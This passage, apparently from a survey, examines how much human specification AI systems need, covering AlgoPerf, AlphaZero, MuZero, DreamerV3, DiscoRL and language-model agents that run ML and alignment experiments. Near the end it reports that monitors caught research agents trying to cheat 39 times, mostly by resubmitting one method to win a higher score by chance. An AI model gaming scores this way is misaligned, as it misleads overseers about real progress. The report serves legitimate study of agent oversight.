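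In their experiments, rescaling PPO's estimates of how good an action is raised both its tuned performance and its sensitivity. Rescaling helps someone who can't tune only if performance rises by more than sensitivity. This happened with one kind of rescaling, which improved the best single configuration. With the other two, sensitivity rose by more, and the best single configuration got worse. Those two variants would rank above plain PPO in a contest with generous tuning, but below it in a contest with one fixed configuration.

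None of the tested variants both improved tuned performance and reduced sensitivity. The experiments covered only five simulated robots, but leaving out any one barely changed the pattern. Although the tasks were similar, they required very different settings.

### A wider account of costs

Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, propose reporting many more costs beside performance. Their list includes data, expert knowledge, human oversight, software, computation, hardware, network facilities and development time. They divide the total into the cost C of creating a system and the cost of each of its n applications:

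total cost = C + C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

Early speech recognition systems needed hours of customisation for each user, but later ones didn't. Spending more on a general system at the start can be worthwhile if it makes each application cheaper. A system that saves its owner money can also burden other people. For example, a company that replaces its call centre staff with voice recognition saves wages, but its customers may spend longer getting help.

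If a user's priorities are known, a formula can combine performance and costs into a single value. Otherwise, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest asking whether a system extends the Pareto surface, the set of systems that no other system matches or beats on every dimension. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* provides enough data to try this with two dimensions, time and machines, on the seven workloads that all three of these algorithms completed:

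| Algorithm | Machines | Time to target (external baseline = 100) | Maximum machine time |
|---|---|---|---|
| External tuning baseline | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| Distributed Shampoo | 5 | 68 | 340 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW (self-tuning) | 1 | 90 | 90 |

The last column assumes that all five machines run until one reaches the target. Shampoo and Schedule-Free AdamW are both on the Pareto surface, since Shampoo is faster and Schedule-Free AdamW needs fewer machines. The baseline isn't, because Schedule-Free AdamW is faster than it and needs fewer machines. Shampoo is the better choice for a company in a hurry, but it could cost a laboratory that pays by the machine-hour nearly four times as much as Schedule-Free AdamW.

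### Costs that the accounts leave out

AlgoPerf doesn't record the work people do before they submit an entry. Dahl and colleagues consider this work nearly impossible to quantify, because a researcher might test a thousand methods and then publish the one that seems to need little tuning. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) describes the same difficulty. Its researchers first guessed the search ranges using their experience with particular networks and training algorithms, and if they had chosen a range poorly, they ran more experiments to select the final one.

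Dahl and colleagues argue that hidden tuning doesn't matter if the resulting algorithm works on new tasks. This is reasonable for users, who benefit from a good default however long it took to find, but it makes AlgoPerf better evidence of how much work remains for users than of how much human work an algorithm required. The contest's test of new tasks was also fairly weak, because the altered workloads used the same datasets with changes such as a different activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output). Ignoring these workloads hardly affected the rankings. The organisers later recommended replacing them with one or two new workloads, partly to save money, since scoring the first competition had taken about 49,000 hours on eight-processor machines.

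The organisers also make decisions that a user with a new problem would have to make alone. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* notes that the targets and time limits tell entrants what result is achievable and roughly how long training should take. People also collected the data, designed the networks and chose the measures of error. An algorithm with a perfect score would therefore automate only one part of human specification.

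Counting tries is a poor measure of human effort. A script can run five configurations while its user does something else, but choosing those five may take an expert weeks. The broader proposal includes expert knowledge and human oversight, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge that these are difficult to estimate.

### The four systems

AlgoPerf compares training algorithms, not finished systems, so it can't rank AlphaZero, TabPFN, the driverless taxi and the coding agent. The distinction between the resources used to create a system and those used to apply it is more useful. TabPFN took a lot of resources to create but needs almost no human work for each new table. The taxi requires further resources in every city, including any adjustments by engineers. For the coding agent, the resources used on each job include the time its user spends writing instructions and checking the result.

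The agent could also enter AlgoPerf by writing a training algorithm. The score would depend on how quickly the algorithm trained each network. It would not include the computing time the agent used to design the algorithm or any help the agent had from people.

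## Game-playing programs from AlphaGo to Dreamer

AlgoPerf tests whether one training algorithm works on several tasks without retuning. Google DeepMind's game-playing programs go further, because their developers also removed other kinds of human input. AlphaGo played only Go and learned partly from expert games. Nine years later, one configuration of DreamerV3 could learn more than 150 tasks. The game-playing programs all use reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards such as points or wins.

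### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It first learned from expert human moves and used separate neural networks to choose moves and judge positions (World Economic Forum, 2017). Its developers also gave it hand-made features, such as the number of empty points next to a group of stones, and a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The search explores many continuations from the current position and concentrates on moves that the networks rate highly.

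AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, dropped the expert games and the hand-made features and merged the two networks into one. It started with random moves and learned by playing against itself. People still supplied the rules, the search method and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game, which turned every position into eight training examples. AlphaZero and MuZero dropped more:

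| What people supplied | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert games | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hand-made features | Yes | No | No | No |
| Symmetries of the board | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rules for the search to use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the legal moves in the current position |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Settings | Tuned for Go | Tuned for Go | Almost the same for three games | Different for board games and Atari |

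AlphaGo Zero was much stronger than the version that beat Lee. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives Elo ratings of 3,739 for the older version and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training. A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the older version by 100 games to 0. According to Google DeepMind (2017), it ran on 4 TPUs (the company's AI chips), while the older version used 48. The expert games were therefore unnecessary, but removing them doesn't explain the whole gain, since the network had also changed.

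AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learns without expert examples. For each position, the network outputs a probability p for every move and a value v, its estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search then explores 800 continuations and records the share π that begins with each move. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network to reduce

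error = (z − v)² − (sum over moves of π × log p) + c × (sum of squared weights)

If the network estimated 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.64. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% but 40% of the continuations the search tried began with that move, the second term pushes the probability towards 40%. The last term keeps the weights small. The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so the network learns from the search's choices instead of the expert games.

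AlphaZero used the same network design, search settings and schedule of learning rates for all three games, as well as the same number of corrections to the network (700,000). Other things differed:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration noise | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Grids of numbers describing a position | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves the network can represent | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
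| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Games against itself | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |

The exploration noise makes the program try moves it would otherwise ignore. Silver and colleagues say it was the only hyperparameter they changed between games, and they scaled it to the typical number of legal moves. People also decided how long a chess or shogi game could run before it was called a draw, and they wrote the rules and the encodings of positions and moves for each game, as someone would have to do for a fourth.

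In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also won 60 of 100 Go games against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. Silver and colleagues didn't repeat the much longer training behind the 5,185 rating, so the match doesn't show whether not using the symmetries weakens the strongest possible Go player.

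Training AlphaZero took a lot of computing power, with 5,000 TPUs generating games and another 64 training the network. Generating the games took about 45,000 TPU-hours for chess and 170,000 for Go.

### MuZero learns the rules it searches with

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which replaces all of this with a learned model. When AlphaZero's search tries a bishop move, a simulator returns the exact new board. MuZero instead gives a neural network the proposed move and an internal description of the position, and the network returns a new description and a predicted reward. The description only has to help the program predict rewards, results and good moves,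 so it doesn't have to resemble a board.

MuZero still needs people to supply a program that runs each game by its actual rules, determines the result and lists the legal moves in the current position. Removing the rules from the search also meant changing the input for chess, where either player can claim a draw after a long stretch without a capture or pawn move. AlphaZero received a counter for this. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero the last 100 positions instead of the last 8 so that it could predict such draws.

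The learned model let MuZero play 57 Atari video games as well as the three board games. Some Atari scores stay below 100 and others reach a million, which is a problem for a search that weighs expected scores against probabilities. The researchers could have entered the highest possible score for each game, but that would have meant adding knowledge about every game. Instead, MuZero rescales each estimate Q using the lowest and highest values it has found in the current search:

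rescaled Q = (Q − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

An estimate of 700 in a search whose values run from 500 to 900 becomes 0.5. MuZero works out this scale for itself, but people chose different values for several other settings:

| | Board games | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations per search | 800 | 50 |
| Examples per correction | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Discount for each step of delay | None | 0.3% |
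| Target for the value estimate | Final result | Next 10 rewards plus an estimate of the rest |
| TPUs used for each game | 1,016 | 40 |

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its median Atari score was 2,041%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, and it beat the previous best program on 42 of the 57 games. But it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall and almost zero on Venture, three games in which a player has to do a lot before earning any points. Human testers scored in the thousands on the first two and over 1,000 on Venture.

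### DreamerV3 and its single configuration

DreamerV3, usually just called Dreamer, also learns a model of its environment. During training, it uses the model to imagine about 15 steps ahead from situations it has met. One network, the critic, estimates the rewards that will follow, and another, the actor, learns to choose actions that lead to higher estimates. When Dreamer plays, the actor chooses each action without searching ahead.

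Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in Nature, attribute Dreamer's range mainly to techniques that make different tasks look similar to the learning algorithm. One of them compresses large numbers:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

A reward of 1 becomes 0.69, a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.9, and a reward of 1 million becomes 13.8. Without this compression, large rewards can produce corrections big enough to make training fail.

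Another technique divides the total rewards that Dreamer predicts by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, or by 1 if the gap is smaller than 1. Totals that range from 0 to 5,000 shrink to roughly 0 to 1. Totals that range from 0 to 0.1 stay as they are, because enlarging them would also enlarge random errors. The setting that controls how much Dreamer explores can then stay the same for every task.

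The Nature study compared Dreamer with methods that other researchers had designed or tuned for particular benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Specialised methods | Dreamer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 57 games | MuZero, Rainbow | Better |
| Atari with two hours of play, 26 games | EfficientZero | Worse, but under different conditions |
| ProcGen, 16 games with random levels | PPG | Better |
| DMLab, 30 tasks in 3D worlds | IMPALA, R2D2+ | Better with a tenth of the data |
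| Simulated robots, joint readings, 20 tasks | DMPO, TD-MPC2 | About equal |
| Simulated robots, camera images, 20 tasks | DrQ-v2, TD-MPC2 | Better |
| BSuite, 23 tests of specific abilities | Boot DQN | Better |

Dreamer also beat PPO, a widely used general method, on every benchmark. Each method used a fixed configuration, and the researchers had tuned PPO's learning rate, batch size and exploration setting. But PPO ran about ten times as fast as Dreamer did at its usual Atari setting, so a user with little computing power might still prefer PPO.

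The averages hide large differences between tasks. In the preprint by Hafner and colleagues, MuZero scored 56,835 on the Atari game Alien, while Dreamer scored 10,977. On Montezuma's Revenge, Dreamer scored 1,852 and MuZero scored 0.

"Single configuration" also needs some qualification. The preprint lists 25 settings with the same values everywhere, but the researchers chose the replay ratio separately for each benchmark. This ratio, the number of remembered steps Dreamer trains on for each new step it takes, ranged from 32 to 1,024. A high ratio gets more learning out of scarce data but requires more computing. In the preprint, the researchers also used a smaller network for the robot tasks because it was faster and did just as well. These choices depended more on the available data and computing than on the content of the tasks, so the central claim holds.

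### How people found the configuration

The configuration came from three generations of human work. The first Dreamer handled only continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints, and the second added Atari. For the third, Hafner and colleagues rejected several established ways of rescaling rewards and controlling exploration because they couldn't find settings that were stable across all the benchmarks. When they removed the new techniques one at a time on 14 tasks, each was essential for some tasks and irrelevant to others.

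Neither version of the paper describes a tuning procedure or gives the number of configurations the researchers tried. They may have used results on many of the 150 tasks to choose the settings, which would make those results weaker evidence of performance on new tasks.

Minecraft is a better test because the researchers used Dreamer's default settings. Training took about nine days on one graphics processor, which made extensive tuning impractical. The task was to find a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and requires a sequence of tools. Dreamer found at least one diamond in all ten training runs without human examples. An earlier system, VPT, had used recordings of human play and 720 graphics processors for nine days. However, by the end of training, Dreamer obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that poor long-term memory may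 be one reason.

The researchers also made the task easier. They gave Dreamer a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way to the diamond, simplified crafting to single commands, and reduced the controls to 25 actions. In the ordinary game, breaking a block can mean holding down a button for 400 steps. The probability that a program choosing at random among 25 actions would do that is (1/25)⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰, so the researchers made blocks break faster. These changes are all human specification that the 25 settings don't include.

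Users may still want to tune Dreamer for tasks outside games. *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control* (2025), for example, includes hyperparameter tuning in its study of traffic lights.

### A learning rule found by a machine

People designed the learning rules for all these programs. A learning rule determines how a program's experience changes its network, and designing one usually takes a lot of trial and error. DiscoRL, another Google DeepMind system, finds a learning rule automatically.

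Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, replace the usual hand-written formula for the error with a second neural network, the meta-network. It receives an agent's predictions and rewards, and its output determines how the agent should change. In simplified form, there are two nested corrections:

new θ = θ − a × (slope of the error that the meta-network defines, as θ changes)

new η = η + b × (slope of the agent's later reward, as η changes)

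Here θ stands for the agent's weights and η for the meta-network's. The meta-network starts random, so its first rule is useless. Hundreds of agents learn with the rule in different environments, and the system changes η in whatever direction would have made them more successful. People still choose the step sizes a and b, the environments and the discovery method.

A hand-designed rule might require an agent to predict total future reward. In DiscoRL, agents also produce outputs with no assigned meaning, and the meta-network can learn to use them. Some of these outputs came to signal that a large reward was near or that the agent's choice of actions was about to become more or less certain.

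The researchers discovered one rule, Disco57, using the 57 Atari games. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a set of notes on the Nature paper, gives its Atari score as 13.86 and reports that it beat the hand-designed rules. The score averages the middle half of the results, on a scale where 1 is human performance. It isn't evidence of transfer, because the rule came from the same games, but Disco57 also performed well on ProcGen and DMLab, which weren't used to discover it.

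Oh and colleagues then added those two benchmarks to the discovery process to produce Disco103. They tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban, and Disco103 performed better. Lehman (2025) notes in a commentary on the work, *AI that develops its own algorithms*, that performance rose with the number of different training environments. This builds on *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), in which a rule discovered entirely on toy problems still achieved some success on Atari.

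Google DeepMind has since used language models for the same purpose. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the better versions, produced learning algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. MuZero wasn't designed for such games. The new algorithms beat the best existing ones the researchers tested them against. They are ordinary code, so people can read and edit them more easily than DiscoRL's network.

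### The dispute over built-in knowledge

The developers of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero said their programs learned "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) argues that this is overstated and that AI researchers should pay more attention to innateness, meaning the structure a system has before it learns anything. Silver and colleagues' account of AlphaZero supports the claim of overstatement, since it lists perfect knowledge of the rules, a network whose layout matches the grid of the board, and encodings of castling and promotion. People also designed the tree search, and AlphaZero would have played much worse without it.

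Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the history of AI in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argues that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first but later holds progress back, and that methods that can use more and more computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually do better. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The computer scientist Satinder Singh made a similar point about AlphaGo Zero, writing that reinforcement learning can do much better than systems that rely on human expertise (quoted in Axios, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017).

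Sutton and Marcus disagree partly about what counts as built-in knowledge. Sutton considers tree search a general method, so AlphaZero's dependence on it fits his "bitter lesson", while Marcus counts it as built-in because the program didn't learn it. Both descriptions are accurate, but it is more useful to ask which parts of a program can be removed without making it perform worse.

Game-playing programs have mostly turned out not to need to be given knowledge of a particular game. AlphaGo Zero played better than earlier versions of AlphaGo without training on expert moves, and MuZero matched AlphaZero without using the rules in its search. According to *Learning to Play*, AlphaZero was the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong.

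General machinery is harder to remove, and its value depends on the task. At Go, MuZero kept improving as it was given more time to search. On Atari, the benefit of more search levelled off at about 100 continuations, and the trained program played well with almost no search. Dreamer acts without search, but it needs rescaling techniques that people designed. Specialised knowledge can also remain useful alongside learning. Silver and colleagues thought some of Stockfish's techniques would probably have made AlphaZero stronger, and Stockfish's developers later replaced its hand-written evaluation of positions with a neural network but kept its specialised search. The evidence therefore supports Sutton's view of knowledge about individual games and Marcus's view of the structure that makes learning possible.

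### Less specification and more generality

In this line of programs, generality grew as people specified less for each task. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero played one game, AlphaZero played three, MuZero played 60, and Dreamer learned more than 150 tasks. Some of the earlier specifications had to be removed before the programs could handle more tasks. AlphaZero couldn't have used Go's symmetries in chess, where pawns move in only one direction, and a search that requires exact rules doesn't work where nobody has written the rules down.

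But removing human input wasn't enough to make a program general. AlphaGo Zero used no expert games or hand-made features and still played only Go. Dreamer could handle a range of tasks largely because of mechanisms its designers added, so each new task took less human work, though designing the algorithm may have taken more. This is also why the two formulas for Kriuk's adaptivity index give different results for a fixed configuration like Dreamer's.

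The generality also belongs to the training method rather than to any one trained program. Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game. The chess network can't play Go, which is why Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" classifies AlphaZero as narrow. Dreamer is also trained from scratch on each task, and its developers list a single model for many domains as future work.

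Games also make it unusually easy for a program to learn without human help, because they provide a score automatically and the program can play them millions of times, much faster than real time and without harming anyone. MuZero's main Atari results used 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A driverless taxi can practise in a simulator, but somebody has to build the simulator and check that it resembles real streets.

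The taxi also has no natural score. Its developers have to decide how much a minute's delay matters compared with a hard stop or a small risk of a collision. A car that learned from a badly chosen score could drive dangerously while appearing to improve. Even in Minecraft, people had to break the goal into 12 rewarded steps. People also still have to choose the rewards for DiscoRL, although it can discover how to learn from them.

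## Language-model agents that run machine-learning experiments

Kriuk classifies foundation models as mostly narrow because people have to adapt them to each use. But coding agents built on foundation models now do some of this adaptation on other models by editing training code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. How far this undermines Kriuk's claim depends on how well the agents adapt models and how much people have to set up for them first.

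### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small example called autoresearch in early 2026. In the announcement, which Garry's List reproduces, Karpathy explains that a person edits a text file of instructions, while the agent edits a training program of about 630 lines. The program trains a small language model on one graphics processor. The agent repeats five steps:

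1. Read the current training code and the results of earlier experiments.
2. Rewrite part of the code, for example by changing a learning rate or adding layers.
3. Train a model for exactly five minutes.
4. Measure the model's error on text held back from training.
5. Keep the new code if the error has fallen, and otherwise go back to the previous version.

An AutoML search does much the same, but it can change only the settings listed in its search space. The agent can also rewrite the training algorithm or the network's design, so nobody has to write a search space for it. People still choose the measure of error and the five-minute limit.

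Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy's suggestion that a swarm of agents could work on any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". This covers much of engineering but excludes questions such as which research direction to pursue, which may take months to answer.

### Agents and Bayesian optimisation with equal budgets

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) used autoresearch to compare nine tuning methods. They gave each method 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor and ran it three times. They measured error in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions. Every method started from Karpathy's configuration, which scores about 0.991.

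Most of the methods could change only 14 settings, such as the number of layers (4 to 24) and several learning rates. A program picked these settings out of the training code automatically, but the researchers chose the range of each one by hand. Two of the methods, TPE and SMAC, are forms of Bayesian optimisation. A third, CMA-ES, draws new configurations around a best guess and moves the guess towards those that do well. Lower scores are better:

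| Method | What it could change | Average best score | Tries that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | Any of the training code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 | 36% |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | Any of the training code | 0.9770 | 5% |
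| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Qwen3.5-27B) | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 15% |
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |

The agent that could change only the 14 settings did worse than random search. It hardly explored, and its consecutive tries were about a seventh as far apart as TPE's. Two other methods, which used the language model inside a Bayesian search, explored too widely. They ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of tries, about as often as random search, although at least one of them had every earlier crash in its input.

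Agents did much better when they could edit the code. Opus 4.6 finished only 0.0002 behind TPE, and the results of both methods varied by about ten times that much between runs. With three runs each, this is a tie, although Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing narrows the gap to the best classical method without closing it. The weaker Qwen model was clearly behind, and a version of it with 0.8 billion parameters gained almost nothing over the starting configuration.

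The tie is more impressive because people had helped TPE by choosing the ranges it searched. The agent's help came from its prompt, which stated the goal and the memory limit but also named three settings likely to cause crashes and advised that "simplicity wins".

The best method, Centaur, combines both approaches. CMA-ES proposes every configuration, and on 30% of tries a language model receives the proposal and the state of the search and can replace the proposal. In one case CMA-ES proposed batches of 61 examples. The model changed this to 64, which suits the hardware better, and chose a pattern of connections that uses less memory. This produced a new best score for that run. However, when the larger Qwen model controlled 80% of the tries, Centaur scored 0.9902, which is worse than CMA-ES alone.

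Other 2026 comparisons favour classical search for picking numbers. On the 30 tuning tasks in *AgentHPOBench* (2026), random search averaged a normalised score of 0.325, while four small open-weight models averaged between 0.089 and 0.134. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) used 48 abstract mathematical functions, where knowledge of neural networks doesn't help. The language model gpt-oss-120b beat CMA-ES on 11 of them with 50 tries per function, and on 9 with 100 tries.

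*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) examines why language models sometimes seem to tune hyperparameters faster than a classical search. On tabular data, the advantage came from the default configuration the model started with. The model's own proposals improved validation results by at most 0.4 percentage points and made no measurable difference on new data. A classical search that started from the same default caught up within a few tries and then overtook the model. Most of the model's apparent skill therefore came from the people who wrote the default.

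These studies tested models that were small or are now several releases old, and Ferreira and colleagues used only one training task. They show that agents don't need to replace Bayesian optimisation, which an agent can run as a tool anyway. They are weaker evidence of what the agents of late 2026 can do with code.

### A problem that people had already optimised

A rough program is easier to improve than one that specialists have worked on for a year. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, therefore gave agents the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agents started from the program that set the 78th record, with a training time of 85.56 seconds.

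To find out how much an agent can spend before a person would be better value, METR interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. An agent with a horizon of $3,000 matches people up to an improvement of 1.2%, or about one second off the record, and people are cheaper beyond that budget.

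After more than $10,000 of spending, the horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and METR thought that about 70% of their changes met the contest maintainer's standards. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran the models' final programs.

Random measurement error can make changes that do nothing look like improvements. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, and each measurement has a random error of 0.2%. The best of the 100 will look about 0.5% faster on average. An agent that keeps every apparent gain will then build on changes that did nothing. The same can happen in AutoML searches.

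METR's estimate of the human cost is rough. Its harness was also inefficient, with experiments accounting for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better harness would have made the runs cheaper but probably wouldn't have raised the largest speed-up. The test also leaves out people working with agents, who may do better than either alone.

### Success rates on OpenAI's own research tasks

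OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete, without human intervention, the tasks that the company's researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

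The agents' success varied a lot with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference code, which runs finished models for users.

An earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how OpenAI made its estimates for January to July. An AI agent classified tasks as successes or failures, and OpenAI grouped them by the estimated time a person would need, excluding tasks whose outcome was unclear. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The time estimates and classifications can also be wrong.

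The tasks also changed between March and October. Researchers may have learned which jobs to delegate, and this alone can raise the average success rate. With success rates of 79% for monitoring and 25% for inference code, an even split of tasks gives an overall rate of 52%. A mix with three-quarters monitoring gives 65.5%, though the agents are no better at either job. The Rundown AI notes that better models and better delegation could both explain the rise, and the published totals don't separate them.

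The earlier report counts a task as a success even if a person helped. In the six months before that report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. The November figures cover unaided work, so they are better evidence of operational autonomy. They are weaker evidence about human specification because a researcher had already chosen and described each task.

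### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task. It then fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

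Here t is the time a human needs for a task, h is the agent's horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 40 hours and a k of 1, an agent has an 83% chance of success on an 8-hour task, 50% on a 40-hour task and 33% on an 80-hour task. It reaches an 80% chance only on tasks of up to 10 hours. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, and the agent may finish the tasks much faster.

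METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish, measured by how long they take a person, has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold per year.

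Long horizons are hard to measure precisely. The version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, partly to make these measurements more precise.

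The type of task matters more for classifying agents. Most of METR's tasks come with a clear goal and a score that software can calculate, so a person has already decided what counts as success. Automatic scores can also miss faults. In METR (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on real software projects and passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. When METR staff reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand, none was good enough to use without changes. A year later, 70% of the best agents' changes to NanoGPT were acceptable, but passing a test still doesn't guarantee that the work is usable.

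OpenAI's figures suggest the same. A leading model succeeds about half the time on METR tasks that represent a week of human work, while agents inside OpenAI succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate and finds that time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones. Some of the difference may come from the extrapolation, since Naam derives those horizons from general benchmark scores. OpenAI's researchers may also select harder tasks for agents, or describe them less fully than a benchmark would.

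Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI reports a similar shortfall in office work. It tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

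### Automated alignment researchers

Agents have done some of their strongest research on problems where people had already decided how to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

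For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes and posted the result to a shared forum before starting again. The agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test data, and a separate monitor checked their code for both.

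The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 0.60 to 0.80 closes half the gap to 1, and a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 closes a tenth. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is 0.22 for these two benchmarks, compared with an ordinary average of 0.30. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by working on only one of them. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

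The agents made progress on all ten failures. The top method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and up to eight hours each. On all seven failures for which people had submitted an idea, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour per agent, a team of five would cost roughly $130 for that time, excluding the cost of training, while a single human idea could cost $1,200. But the comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise about 150 methods, whereas the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results.

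In a fairer test, the researchers gave the agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups performed about equally well. At least for these problems, people didn't need to specify the research approach.

People specified nearly all of the experimental setup, including the ten failures, the three to five benchmarks for each, the models to train, the time limits and the rules. These choices affected the results, since methods that agents developed using only one benchmark didn't work more generally. Monitors that people had built caught the agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, most often by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

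An earlier study by Anthropic had the same structure. Nine agents spent 800 hours in total looking for a better way to train a model without correct labels. They closed 97% of the gap to a model trained with correct labels, at a cost of about $18,000. Here, too, the agents could tell from a single number whether they were succeeding.

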